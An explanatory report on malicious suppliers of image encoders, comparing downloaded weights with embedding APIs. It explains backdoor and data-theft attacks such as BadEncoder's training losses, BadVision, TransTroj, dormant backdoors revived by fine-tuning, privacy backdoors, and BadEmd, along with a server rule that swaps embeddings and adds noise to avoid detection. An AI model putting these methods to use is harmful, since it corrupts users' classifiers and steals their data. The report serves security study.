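# Malicious suppliers of image encoders: model hubs compared with embedding APIs

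## Two ways to supply an image encoder, and what a malicious supplier is

An image encoder, or vision backbone, is a neural network that turns a picture into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures with similar content get similar embeddings, so people can use embeddings instead of pixels to sort photographs, search them or feed them to a chatbot. Training a good encoder takes many images and a lot of computing, so most users take one that somebody else has trained.

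*Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways that users get access to an image encoder. They can download its weights (the learned numbers, or parameters, that determine its behaviour) from a model hub such as Hugging Face and run it on their own machines. Or they can send their images to a company that runs the encoder itself and returns only embeddings through an API, an interface that programs call over the internet. This second arrangement is usually called encoder-as-a-service (EaaS). Either way, the user's product depends on a network that the user did not make. The security question is what a dishonest supplier could do from that position, and how much of it a user could notice.

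### How an encoder is reused

Users commonly leave the encoder frozen (unchanged). They pass each labelled picture through it, keep the embedding, and train a small model, called the downstream classifier, on the embeddings and labels. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of reuse among the common uses of large pretrained models. Some suppliers design encoders for it. For example, *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's encoder family of the same name as a single frozen backbone that can serve many tasks.

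A small example shows how lopsided the division of labour is. One mid-sized DINOv3 model has 85.7 million parameters and turns a picture x into an embedding z = f(x) of 768 numbers. Suppose the user wants to tell ten classes apart. The simplest classifier is linear: for each class k it computes a score

s_k = w_k · z + b_k

and picks the class with the highest score. Each w_k holds 768 numbers and each b_k is one more, so the whole classifier has 10 × 768 + 10 = 7,690 parameters. For every parameter the user trained, the supplier provided about 11,100.

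Parameter counts measure the encoder's contribution only crudely, but accuracy results also suggest that the contribution is large. Mecharbat, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Carve VFM*, froze a DINOv3 model of 21.6 million parameters, trained only a linear classifier on top, and got 96.0% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Odonnat and colleagues got 98.8% with a DINOv3 model of about 307 million parameters. The approach is also useful in marine biology. Rost, Figlia and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings*, sorted underwater photographs into 20 categories using the 768-number DINOv3 encoder, which had not been adapted to underwater scenes. With 13 labelled pictures per category they reached a macro F1 (an accuracy measure that weights all categories equally)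 of 81.8%. With all 6,559 training pictures they reached 91.5%, against a published 88.9% for a network that other researchers had trained end to end on the same data.

Sometimes the user doesn't train anything. Encoders such as OpenAI's CLIP come with a matching text encoder, and the user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a stop sign". The system embeds the sentences and the picture, then picks the sentence whose embedding is closest in direction to the picture's. The supplier provides everything except the class names.

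The downstream classifier receives only the embedding z, not the picture. If two pictures have the same embedding, the classifier must give them the same label, however carefully the user trained it. A supplier who can choose a picture's embedding can therefore choose its label. To find an embedding for "stop sign", the supplier only has to embed a picture of a stop sign.

### One training picture and one test picture

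Suppose a user is building a classifier for ten kinds of traffic sign. The user has a training photograph labeled "stop", and a camera will later deliver an unlabeled test photograph.

With downloaded weights, the user's own machine runs the encoder on the training photograph, gets 768 numbers, pairs them with the label "stop" and trains the classifier. The same machine later embeds the test photograph, and the classifier returns a label. Ordinarily the supplier sees neither photograph, never learns the label and may not know that the classifier exists. The file on the user's disk stays the same until the user replaces it. If the encoder performs badly on ten signs, the user can train it further, which changes the supplier's encoder as well as the user's classifier.

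A user who runs the encoder on their own machine may still be running a program that the supplier wrote. Weights are only numbers, and some program has to do the arithmetic. Often that program comes from a standard library, but some suppliers ship their own modelling code with the weights, and the setting trust_remote_code=True instructs the library to execute it. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes hidden behaviour in such code, in a modified copy of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. To the user, loading the modified copy looks the same as loading the original.

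With an embedding API, the user sends the training photograph to the provider, whose machine runs the encoder and returns 768 numbers. The user pairs these with the label "stop" and trains the classifier locally, so the provider never receives the label. The user must also send the test photograph, and every later one for as long as the product is in use. *StolenEncoder* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with ordinary machine learning as a service, where the provider also runs the classifier and returns a finished prediction. Its real-world example was Clarifai's paid embedding service, on which training and testing four classifiers cost $931.60. *REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) adds that the customer cannot fine-tune an encoder that is on the provider's server. Providers also sell text embeddings this way, which *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models*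 (2025) calls embeddings-as-a-service.

The provider of an embedding API sees every picture, which account sent it, and when. It does not have the labels, though some are obvious from the picture, as with a photograph of a stop sign. Nothing technical forces the provider to use the same encoder for every request. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes language model providers that run a cheaper model than the customer believes, reuse stored answers, or alter particular responses to steer the customer's decisions. An embedding provider could do the same with vectors. Someone who downloads weights can examine a fixed encoder, but an API customer can examine only the vectors the provider returns.

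End users send a picture to the user's finished product and get a label back. An attacker can exploit a tampered encoder by sending a picture as an end user, with no special access to the product.

### Backdoors, triggers and two kinds of access

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone places in a model and that appears only when a chosen signal, called the trigger, is present. The trigger can be as plain as a small patch in the bottom right corner of the picture, but it can also be hard to see. *GhostEncoder* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023), for example, hides a string of text in faint noise that differs from one picture to the next.

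An encoder returns embeddings rather than labels, so a backdoor in an encoder works by moving the embedding of any picture that carries the trigger towards the embeddings of the attacker's chosen class. The user's classifier, though honestly trained, then assigns the picture to that class. Pictures without the trigger get nearly the same embeddings as they would without the backdoor, so testing accuracy on ordinary pictures won't reveal it.

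What a user can do about this depends on their access to the encoder. People who download an encoder have weight access, which means they can read its parameters and compute gradients through it. A gradient measures how the output would change if a pixel or parameter changed slightly. API customers have query access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs.

A customer who can only query an encoder can still learn a lot about it. Fu and colleagues, who wanted to identify the encoder inside other people's products, estimated gradients by nudging a picture in random directions and comparing the embeddings. At their settings this takes 200 queries per step and a million per encoder, which they estimate would cost no more than $100. Liu and colleagues trained a working imitation of Clarifai's encoder for $16. Both methods assume that the service computes the same function for every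 query, which a malicious provider could avoid doing. Embeddings can also vary slightly when the provider is honest. When Rost and colleagues ran the same encoder repeatedly on Apple hardware, the embeddings differed by about one part in a million, so a customer who compares two vectors has to allow for small differences.

### From two attackers to six supplier positions

The standard reference for this threat is *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021), which showed how to plant a backdoor in a trained image encoder so that classifiers built on it inherit the backdoor. The paper considers two attackers. One is an untrusted service provider who trains an encoder, adds a backdoor and shares it with customers. The other is a malicious third party who takes a clean encoder from its maker, adds a backdoor and republishes it, for instance on GitHub. Neither attacker sees the customer's labelled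 data or interferes with the classifier's training. Each needs a set of unlabelled images and at least one example of the class that the trigger should make the classifier predict.

Jia and colleagues note that the attack applies only when a customer uses an encoder from an untrusted source. That is fair, but it can be hard to tell which sources count as untrusted. A user who trusts Meta may well get a Meta encoder from someone else. The timm account, which belongs to a widely used Python library of vision models, offers the largest DINOv3 model as a 26.9 GB file, as Hugging Face's *vit_7b_patch16_dinov3.lvd1689m* page shows. Another account, kerasformers, offers a smaller one converted for a different software framework. Its Hugging Face page, *dinov3-vitl16-pretrain-lvd1689m*, has the same model name as Meta's original, and only the account name before the slash differs. Microsoft's *Facebook-DinoV2-Image-Embeddings-ViT-Base*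 entry lists an earlier Meta encoder in the Azure catalogue. None of this is suspicious, because encoders are normally converted and re-hosted, but each step adds a party whom the user has to trust, often without noticing.

It helps to separate six positions from which a backdoor could enter.

| Position | What the attacker controls | Downloaded weights | Embedding API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original publisher | Training and first release | Yes | Yes, if the publisher runs a service |
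| Republisher | A converted, repackaged or re-uploaded copy | Yes | Yes, as host of another party's encoder |
| Impersonator | A name that users mistake for a trusted supplier's | Yes | Possible, but the impostor needs a working service |
| Intruder | A supplier's account or servers, or the hub itself | Yes, for downloads after the break-in | Yes, for all traffic during the break-in |
| Insider | An employee's access at the supplier | Yes, up to each release | Yes, up to each release and at every request |
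| Honest supplier with poisoned data | Some of the training pictures, from outside | Yes | Yes |

BadEncoder's attackers are the original publisher and the republisher. The caveat fits the other four positions badly, because there the customer does trust the encoder, but mistakenly. The victim of an impersonator believes the encoder comes from a reputable company. The victims of an intruder, an insider or poisoned data are right about where it comes from and get a backdoor anyway. *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes an insider attack in which an employee adds backdoor examples to the training set and removes them after training. Poisoning from outside requires even less of the attacker. Wang and colleagues describe attacks in which someone contaminates a small part of the training data and has no control over the training. Encoders that learn from the open web are exposed to such attacks.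 The DINOv3 model that Rost and colleagues used, for example, descends from one that Meta trained on roughly 1.7 billion web images.

All six positions exist in both settings, though impersonation fits an API awkwardly. The settings differ most in timing. A supplier of weights has to place the backdoor before the user downloads the file, without knowing much about the user. An API provider can wait, look at the customer's pictures, and decide what to do with each request. The positions can also combine, because a service that runs an encoder from a hub passes on whatever the hub delivered and adds its own staff and servers, which could also be malicious or compromised.

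### What a plausible threat requires

An attack that is possible from some position is not necessarily likely. A plausible malicious supplier needs wide adoption, technical ability, a motive, an advantage over easier attacks, and a tolerable risk of being identified.

A malicious supplier first needs adoption, because a backdoored encoder does no harm unless someone uses it. Fu and colleagues write that real applications usually rely on encoders from a few reputable technology companies. They use this claim to justify a short list of candidates for their own attack but give no count, so it is at best a sensible guess. If it is true, it hurts the unknown republisher most, who has to win users away from familiar names. The impersonator and the intruder exploit another supplier's audience because they could not build their own. An attack on one particular victim doesn't need a large audience,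 but the supplier must get the encoder to that victim.

The money and skill a malicious supplier needs depend heavily on its position. Training CLIP took 592 GPUs 432 hours, according to figures Liu and colleagues cite, or about 29 years of a single GPU's time. A new publisher who wants users must pay for training on roughly that scale. A republisher avoids that expense by starting from the finished encoder. A fraudulent API provider could avoid most of it by imitating an existing encoder. Liu and colleagues trained an imitation of CLIP in 53.9 hours on one GPU, and classifiers built on it kept at least 93% of the original's accuracy. Money and skill are therefore weak barriers for anyone who starts with someone else's encoder, though an intruder also needs the skill to break in.

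It is harder than it seems to explain why a supplier would plant a backdoor. The attacker benefits when a particular classifier gives a particular wrong answer, and someone has to present the trigger to that classifier at the right moment. The attacker in BadEncoder chooses the target tasks and classes in advance. Someone who uploads weights to a hub usually has to guess them, and may never learn which products contain the encoder. An API provider has less to guess, because the customer's images reveal the task.

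Even an attacker with a motive has alternatives to a backdoor. Qu and colleagues discuss adversarial examples, which are pictures with a small, carefully computed change that makes a classifier fail. Anyone with a public encoder's weights can try to compute such changes without having supplied the encoder. A backdoor is more convenient because one trigger is meant to work on any picture with no fresh computation. A supplier on a hub could also include malicious code with the weights to attack the user's computer directly, which is more useful to most criminals than a wrong label. A malicious API provider already has its customers' pictures and could keep or sell them without altering any embeddings.

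The risk of being identified also differs between attackers. Published weights are durable evidence because everyone who downloaded the file has an exact copy, and an investigator can examine it years later with methods that did not exist at the time of release. That risk may be acceptable to someone using a throwaway account, but a large company would be risking its reputation. An API provider can stop the manipulation at any time, leaving the customer with old vectors and no encoder to compare them with. Someone who poisons web pictures may be the hardest to trace, but has the least control over what the finished encoder does.

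## Attack experiments on encoders released as weights

Most experiments with backdoored image encoders build on BadEncoder, in which Jia and colleagues fine-tune a clean encoder f into a backdoored one, f′.

The attacker's unlabelled pictures, called shadow images, stand in for the ordinary pictures that users will feed to the encoder. The example of the target class is the reference image r. If e is the trigger and x ⊕ e is picture x with the trigger pasted in, training minimises the sum of these terms:

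L0 = −(average over shadow images x of cos(f′(x ⊕ e), f′(r)))

L1 = −cos(f′(r), f(r))

L2 = −(average over shadow images x of cos(f′(x), f(x)))

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and each term falls as the cosine rises, so a lower value means closer agreement. L0 moves the embedding of every picture with the trigger towards that of the reference image. L1 keeps the reference image's embedding where the clean encoder put it. Jia and colleagues call L0 and L1 together the effectiveness loss. L2 is the utility loss, which keeps the embeddings of ordinary pictures where the clean encoder put them. The attacker can weight the terms differently, but equal weights worked well.

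The user's classifier inherits the backdoor because the encoder gives pictures with the trigger embeddings close to that of the reference image. The classifier normally labels the reference image correctly, so it gives those pictures the same label. Training the classifier better doesn't help the user and, if anything, helps the attacker, who needs the reference image to be labeled correctly.

Jia and colleagues tested each term by removing it, using STL10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with "truck" as the target. The full attack succeeded on 99.73% of pictures with the trigger. Without L0 the rate was 9.48%, about chance for ten classes, and without L1 it was 59.15%. Removing L2 cut the classifier's ordinary accuracy from about 76% to 50%, as expected, but it also cut attack success to 9.09%, because the damaged encoder was so poor that the classifier no longer recognised the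 reference truck. An attacker therefore has to preserve the encoder's quality for the backdoor to work, even if they don't care about hiding it.

### BadEncoder's results

In the traffic-sign experiment, Jia and colleagues trained a small encoder on CIFAR-10 and planted a backdoor in it. They then trained a classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign on its embeddings. The trigger was a white square of 10 × 10 pixels in the corner of a 32 × 32 picture, about a tenth of the image. When the square was added to test pictures, the classifier labelled 98.64% of them "priority sign". With the clean encoder, the figure was 2.79%.

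They repeated the attack on two encoders that other people had trained and released, Google's ImageNet encoder and OpenAI's CLIP. In these experiments, the square covered about 5% of the picture.

| Encoder and task | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, backdoored encoder | Target label on triggered pictures, clean encoder | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 encoder, traffic signs | 81.84% | 82.27% | 2.79% | 98.64% |
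| Google ImageNet encoder, traffic signs | 76.53% | 78.42% | 5.47% | 98.93% |
| Google ImageNet encoder, STL10 | 95.66% | 95.68% | 10.24% | 99.99% |
| CLIP with trained classifier, traffic signs | 82.36% | 82.14% | 5.37% | 99.33% |
| CLIP with trained classifier, STL10 | 97.09% | 96.69% | 10.00% | 99.81% |
| CLIP with class sentences only, traffic signs | 29.83% | 29.84% | 1.96% | 99.82% |
| CLIP with class sentences only, STL10 | 94.60% | 92.80% | 10.08% | 99.96% |

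A careful user might notice the largest loss of accuracy in the table, 1.8 points for CLIP on STL10 without a trained classifier. The 99.82% for traffic signs without a trained classifier is less alarming than it looks, because the clean system already got 70% of the signs wrong, making it too inaccurate for use on a road.

The attack doesn't need shadow images from the encoder's training data. Jia and colleagues didn't have CLIP's training data, so they used CIFAR-10 images. In another test, they attacked the CIFAR-10 encoder using 10,000 photographs of food, and the attack success rate on traffic signs was still 93.27%.

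The attack is much more sensitive to the choice of reference image. With three different truck pictures from the web, its success rate was 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%. The classifier had mislabelled the second and third trucks, so it gave pictures with the trigger the same wrong labels. Using all three references at once brought the rate back to 99.24%. A real supplier can't see the user's classifier to check which trucks it recognises, but can reduce this risk with little effort by using several reference images.

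### Encoders inside vision-language models

A tampered encoder can make a vision-language model describe things that are not in the image, whereas a classifier can only return one of a fixed set of labels. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, tested this with an attack they call BadVision. They altered a version of CLIP, which LLaVA-1.5 uses, and EVA, which MiniGPT-4 uses. The developers of both vision-language models keep the encoder frozen throughout training, so a backdoor in the encoder remains unchanged in the finished model.

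Making LLaVA or MiniGPT-4 respond as if an image showed a particular scene is harder than fooling a classifier. To fool a classifier, an attacker only has to move a short embedding across a decision boundary, but these models read the encoder's internal features, which can run to more than 40,000 numbers. Liu and Zhang therefore optimise the trigger before changing the encoder. They look for a faint noise pattern, changing no pixel by more than 8 parts in 255, that already moves the clean encoder's output towards that of a chosen target picture. They then fine-tune the encoder to move the output the rest of the way, which changes its weights less than if the trigger were an arbitrary white square. The training also penalises strong reactions to other noise patterns, which makes the backdoor harder to detect.

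The target was a picture of a cat lying on a carpet. Liu and Zhang counted the attack as successful when the model's caption for an unrelated picture containing the trigger described the cat. On five image datasets, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with LLaVA and 98% to 99% of the time with MiniGPT-4. LLaVA's scores on ordinary pictures fell by an average of 1.4 points across eight benchmarks. The same encoder also worked without further tampering in a larger version of LLaVA with 13 billion parameters. In a driving example, LLaVA is shown an image of a red light that contains the trigger and advises the driver to keep going.

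In this test, the BadEncoder attack averaged 2.2% success on the CLIP encoder and ruined LLaVA's performance on ordinary pictures, though it reached 99% to 100% success on EVA. This doesn't contradict the earlier CLIP results, because Liu and Zhang limited the white square so that its total pixel change matched that of their own faint trigger, and they counted a recognisable cat as success where Jia and colleagues had counted a label. They suggest that CLIP is too small to learn BadEncoder's backdoor and keep its normal function. Still, an attack's success rate for classification may be a poor guide to its success in other uses of the same encoder.

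Liu and Zhang also tried one universal noise pattern on unaltered encoders, an attack that doesn't require supplying the encoder. It produced the cat in an average of 25% of LLaVA's captions, but only 2% of MiniGPT-4's. They regard this as ineffective, and the pattern barely changed LLaVA's benchmark scores. But a 25% success rate might be enough for an attacker who can try several pictures. Tampering with the encoder is more reliable, though how much that matters depends on the target.

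Poisoning the training data from outside gave attackers even less control. Liu and Zhang tested two such attacks on CLIP encoders, including one called BadCLIP. Neither made the embeddings of triggered pictures noticeably more similar to the target picture's embedding, and the largest rise in similarity was from 0.232 to 0.265. Outsiders may be able to change a class label this way, but these attacks could not make the encoder embed a picture as a chosen scene.

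### When users fine-tune the whole encoder

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, overstates the reach of BadEncoder, BadCLIP and BadVision when it describes them together as attacks in which a single compromised encoder spreads its backdoor to all downstream tasks. BadEncoder's attacker picks particular tasks and classes, and the experiments so far mostly left the encoder frozen. A user who fine-tunes the whole encoder changes the weights that hold the backdoor. The encoder may then lose the backdoor, because the user's pictures don't contain the trigger and so nothing in the training reinforces its effect.

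Older attacks often fail when the user fine-tunes the encoder. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 attack whose success rate dropped from 99% to 0% when the user retrained every layer. *Context is the Key* (2024) reports that fine-tuning vision transformers that edit pictures removed the backdoor on simpler tasks, such as taking rain out of photographs, but not on every task. Liu and Zhang's backdoor held up better, still succeeding 94.17% of the time after three passes over 30,000 clean pictures. That was a single, fairly light round of fine-tuning, so the result gives only a rough idea of how long the backdoor would last.

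In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed an attack called TransTroj to survive fine-tuning. They reasoned that fine-tuning erases the encoder's response to a trigger such as a white square because the trigger never appears in the user's data, whereas pictures of the target class do. They therefore optimise the trigger until the clean encoder gives pictures carrying it embeddings similar to those of the target class, such as dogs. When the user later trains on real dogs, that training should help to preserve the backdoor. The attacker needs at most ten reference images. Wang and colleagues report success rates near 100% on most of six tasks after fine-tuning the entire model.

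Jin and colleagues go further and try to make the backdoor dormant at release, so that the user's own clean training wakes it. Their method has several steps:

1. The attacker collects pictures like the ones the user will probably have, and fine-tunes several copies of the clean encoder on them as rehearsals.
2. The attacker optimises one trigger that does nothing in the original encoder but works in all the rehearsed copies.
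3. The attacker trains the encoder on the user's probable task and the backdoor together.
4. The attacker trains it again to suppress the backdoor, then publishes it.

On RESISC, a collection of aerial photographs in 45 classes, the released version of one encoder gave the attacker's label to 0.01% of pictures with the trigger. After the simulated user fine-tuned it on clean pictures, the rate rose to 87.05%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures was 92.87%. Four earlier attacks had rates between 2% and 22% on the same task. The comparison did not include TransTroj, so it is unclear which of the two newer attacks lasts longer.

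The third step seems to matter most. When Jin and colleagues saved the poisoned encoder at different stages of training, the versions that were better at the aerial task later kept more of the backdoor. They think the backdoor and the task then rely on the same features, so the user can't easily overwrite one without the other. Learning the task isn't enough, though. One of the earlier attacks also learned it fairly well, to 68% accuracy, but ended at about 12% success. The trigger also matters. With plain noise or a wave pattern in place of the optimised trigger, the backdoor looked strong after poisoning but mostly disappeared in fine-tuning.

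The usual attack success rate includes pictures that already belong to the target class, which inflates it badly when there are few classes. Jin and colleagues therefore also report a flip rate, the share of pictures from other classes that change to the target label when the trigger appears. In a two-class task, finding tumours in tissue slides, one earlier attack had a success rate of 57% but a flip rate of 1.89%.

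Judged by flip rate, the new attack still works, but less reliably, when the attacker's and user's pictures come from different collections. The researchers prepared the attack on RESISC and fine-tuned on UC Merced, another aerial collection, with "parking lot" as the target. The flip rate was 87.46% for a ResNet-50 encoder, 48.91% for CLIP and 39.74% for DINOv2, the family that preceded DINOv3. The CLIP figure varied a lot between runs.

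The attack can fail if the attacker guesses wrong about the user's data. Jin and colleagues prepared an encoder for photographs of house numbers, where the flip rate after fine-tuning was 45.22%. When the user instead fine-tuned on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the rate fell to 0.04%, even though the two tasks have the same ten labels and might well look the same to an outsider. The backdoor can also disappear if the user's data includes most of the pictures that the attacker poisoned, with their correct labels. Jin and colleagues do not claim that the attack transfers to unrelated tasks.

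Many users choose a method between freezing the encoder and fully fine-tuning it. LoRA, for instance, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Jin and colleagues' backdoor succeeded 54.98% of the time in a single LoRA run that trained 2.54% of the parameters. *BadBone* (2026) studies backdoors under visual prompt learning, where the user trains a small addition to the encoder's input. So far there is much less evidence on these lighter methods than on freezing or full fine-tuning.

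### Stealing the user's training pictures

A supplier may want to obtain the user's data more than to cause wrong labels. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed how to build a pretrained model that stores some of the user's training pictures in its weights during fine-tuning. The user's ordinary training procedure copies the pictures, so the supplier writes no malicious code.

The simplest version uses one unit of the network, which computes

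h = max(0, w · x + b)

for a picture x. The attacker sets w and b so that very few pictures make h positive. When one does, a training step with learning rate η changes the unit's numbers as follows, where g measures how the training error depends on h:

change in w = −η g x

change in b = −η g

Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives x, the picture. Anyone who knows the original w and b and can read the new values can do this.

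Fine-tuning goes on for thousands more steps, and each new picture that activates the unit would blur the stored one. Feng and Tramèr prevent this by making the unit shut off after its first activation. They amplify its output so strongly that the picture that activates it is almost certainly misclassified. The training step that corrects the error pushes the unit so far below zero that no later picture can activate it. With C classes, this works with probability 1 − 1/C, or 99.9% for 1,000 classes.

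A vision transformer needs a more elaborate backdoor because it splits a picture into patches, and the attacker has to capture all the patches of one picture together. Feng and Tramèr gave up some of the network's ordinary features to make room for this. They fine-tuned the result on Caltech 101, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, and recovered recognisable greyscale copies of whole training pictures from the fine-tuned weights. The classifier reached 83% accuracy, which is lower than the untampered model would have reached. They suggest that an attacker could hide the loss by releasing a larger model. They also excluded fine-tuning runs in which the backdoor wrecked the model, reasoning that a user would notice and try again with other settings.

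The attack requires the user to fine-tune the whole model, because a frozen encoder can't store anything new. The supplier must also get the fine-tuned weights, which is easy if the user publishes them on a hub, as many people do, but not if the model stays on a company's servers. With query access alone, Feng and Tramèr recovered a picture from a much simpler network in under 10,000 queries, but didn't do so for a transformer. Query access is enough for the lesser aim of finding out whether a particular picture was in the training set. A separate paper by Wen and colleagues with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), reports that this kind of attack works on image encoders too.

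Freezing the encoder therefore protects against this kind of theft but preserves a BadEncoder-style backdoor. Fine-tuning weakens many backdoors but makes data theft possible if the encoder was built for it. Neither is a safe default for an encoder from an untrusted supplier.

### What the attacker has to decide before release

All of these attackers finish their work before the user starts, so they have to guess what the user will do. They can easily cover several possible tasks, because BadEncoder can put several backdoors in one encoder. Jia and colleagues used a different coloured square for each of three tasks and got success rates of 93.35%, 100% and 100%. It is harder to guess how the user will train and on what data. Jin and colleagues' attacker needs pictures from the right field in advance, such as public chest X-rays for a pneumonia detector. This favours a supplier with a particular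 victim in mind. A supplier who hopes to attack many unknown users has to rely mostly on those who freeze the encoder.

The supplier also gets no sign of whether the backdoor survived. If it can identify and reach the finished product, it could test the backdoor by sending a picture with the trigger, but that may leave the trigger in somebody's logs. If the attack failed, the supplier has to publish a new version and persuade the user to install it.

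Nobody can update a backdoor in a file that users already have, so a detector published later may catch it. Jia and colleagues found in 2021 that the detectors they tried missed BadEncoder. By 2023 other researchers had published a detector that caught it in both CLIP and EVA in Liu and Zhang's tests. BadVision evades that detector, but a better one may still catch the copies already released.

The experiments also make the trigger easy to deliver, because the researchers add it directly to the image file, with the exact pixels in the exact position. This is realistic for a website that accepts uploads. But a camera on a car would see a white sticker from different distances and angles, and a noise pattern limited to 8 parts in 255 might not survive printing. The success rates above therefore don't predict how well the attacks would work on road signs.

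The biggest gap in these experiments is that they don't test whether users would choose the altered encoder, because in each one the researchers act as both supplier and user. Wang and colleagues mention that an attacker might trick people into downloading it, for example by hijacking a web address, but they don't test this. The technical goal of these attacks doesn't help attract users either. A BadEncoder copy of CLIP is meant to perform as well as CLIP, which people can already get from OpenAI.

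## Attack experiments and analysis for encoders served through an API

An embedding provider sees the customer's training and test images, so it doesn't have to guess the task in advance, as a supplier of weights does. It can behave well while the customer evaluates the service, then change the encoder a month later. It can also cheat one customer while serving the others properly.

An API supplier's most useful power is that it can change the encoder's output before returning it. The output passes through ordinary server code, which can return any list of numbers of the right length. Changing the numbers can have an honest purpose, such as protecting the encoder from theft. Liu and colleagues tried this by altering every embedding before returning it. In one test they kept the 100 largest of 512 numbers and set the rest to zero. A traffic-sign classifier trained and tested on the altered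 embeddings was 72.85% accurate, compared with 74.97% on the originals. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) write in *BESA* that many providers already alter embeddings to deter theft, but their example is Liu and colleagues' experiment, not a commercial service.

Lacking the customer's labels and classifier hardly hinders a dishonest service when the images show traffic signs. It matters more when a hospital trains a classifier on skin photographs and biopsy results, because the service receives only the photographs. The service could still spoil the classifier's answers by returning nonsense embeddings, but it would struggle to make the classifier give a particular wrong answer.

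### A swapped embedding

Take the customer from the earlier example, who is building a classifier for ten kinds of traffic sign. While embedding the training pictures, the service notices a clear photograph r of a priority-road sign and stores its embedding, v = f(r). It also returns v to the customer as usual, and the customer trains the classifier on v with the label "priority road". Months later, the service starts applying this rule to each new picture x:

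returned embedding = v, if x is a selected picture

returned embedding = f(x), otherwise

Suppose the selected picture shows a stop sign. The customer's classifier computes w_k · v + b_k for each class, exactly as it would for the priority-road photograph, and outputs "priority road", even though the encoder is clean and the customer has made no mistake.

The rule achieves the same effect as BadEncoder more effectively, using a lookup instead of training. A BadEncoder attacker has to limit the damage to the embeddings of ordinary pictures, but here every picture outside the selection gets exactly the embedding that the clean encoder computes. It is also easier to choose a good reference image. A poor choice can ruin a BadEncoder attack, but the service can choose a picture that the customer trained on, which the classifier will almost certainly label correctly.

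A careless service would leave a clue. Two different photographs should practically never have the same 768 numbers, so a customer who stores embeddings could search for duplicates. The service can avoid this by returning v + δ, where δ is a small random change. If s_k is the score of class k for the original v, and p is "priority road", the wrong label survives as long as

(w_p − w_k) · δ > −(s_p − s_k)

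for every other class k. In other words, the change must not use up the lead that "priority road" has over the other classes. The service doesn't know the customer's w_k, but it can keep δ much smaller than the usual differences between its embeddings of priority-road signs, which the classifier has to tolerate anyway.

Selecting the pictures is the harder part. The service could use a separate detector to look for a trigger, such as a sticker on a stop sign. Its staff can test the detector on the customer's earlier pictures and adjust it if it misses stickers at some distances or angles, which a publisher of weights can't do after release. The service could also select pictures without a trigger, such as pictures of stop signs that one account sends on one afternoon, so nobody has to go near the sign. A backdoor in an encoder can't normally do this, because the encoder receives only the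 picture, not the account name or date.

No experiment is needed to show that a server can return a stored vector, but it is less certain how well the server could select the right pictures in practice. Its detector would have to catch the target without reacting so often to other pictures that the customer might notice the errors.

### When a backdoor in the weights still matters

A dishonest company that controls its own server has little reason to tamper with its encoder. Tampering requires training, usually reduces accuracy, and leaves evidence in a file that colleagues may later examine. A backdoor in the weights is more useful to people who can't change the server code.

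One such person is an employee who helps train the encoder but has no access to the program that serves it. If the backdoor gets into the release, it keeps working after the employee has left, and colleagues who review the server code will find nothing wrong. Someone outside the company could try to do the same by poisoning the training images. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) lists closed, API-based CLIP services among the places where this could happen.

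An honest service can also deploy an encoder that somebody tampered with before the service downloaded it. Every customer then inherits the backdoor without using a hub. They are worse off than people who downloaded the file themselves, because they can't inspect the weights and must rely on the service to do it.

In all these cases, an accomplice can deliver the trigger by submitting a picture to the customer's product, which forwards it to the embedding service. If the conspirators did control the server, they could make its code check for the same trigger instead of modifying the encoder.

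### A backdoor for each customer

In *Is Embedding-as-a-Service Safe?*, Bagwe, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested BadEmd, an attack that a malicious embedding provider could carry out without access to the customer's labels or classifier. They embedded text with the language models BERT and RoBERTa, so the results are not direct evidence about images. No equivalent experiment with a malicious image-embedding service seems to have been published.

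The provider first uses an existing attack to make the encoder react to a set of rare words and symbols, such as "cf" and "ljubljana". It then freezes the encoder and changes only a soft prompt, a short sequence of learned numbers that the server adds in front of the customer's text. Each customer has a separate prompt, so an attack on one doesn't affect the others. The provider trains a starting prompt on public datasets so that it adapts quickly to new tasks.

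Once a customer starts sending texts, the provider's staff label some of them by hand and train a stand-in for the customer's classifier. They find the trigger word that the stand-in associates most closely with the label they want, then adjust the prompt until the word reliably produces that label. They restart the stand-in from scratch in each round of training so that the prompt doesn't depend on one classifier.

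The table shows results with BERT on four tasks, for customers whose finished product is open to the public. UOR, the earlier attack that BadEmd starts from, does not adapt to each customer.

| Task | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, UOR | Attack success rate, UOR | Accuracy, BadEmd | Attack success rate, BadEmd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST5 (sentiment) | 52.17% | 46.00% | 92.92% | 48.55% | 100.00% |
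| AG News (topics) | 91.35% | 85.75% | 98.07% | 86.55% | 100.00% |
| Yahoo (topics) | 62.48% | 47.70% | 89.83% | 59.94% | 98.80% |
| DBpedia (topics) | 98.14% | 94.75% | 91.36% | 97.84% | 96.52% |

The attack needs few labelled texts. On SST5, 100 of them gave a success rate of 99.70%, almost the same as all 8,544. The stand-in doesn't have to match the customer's classifier closely, and the attack succeeded 99.94% of the time even when the stand-in had one layer and the customer's classifier had three. Success rates also stayed above 96% for private products, whose predictions the provider can't see. A customer could try ONION, a defence that looks for words that make a sentence improbable, but the attack still succeeded at least 87.65% of the time on average.

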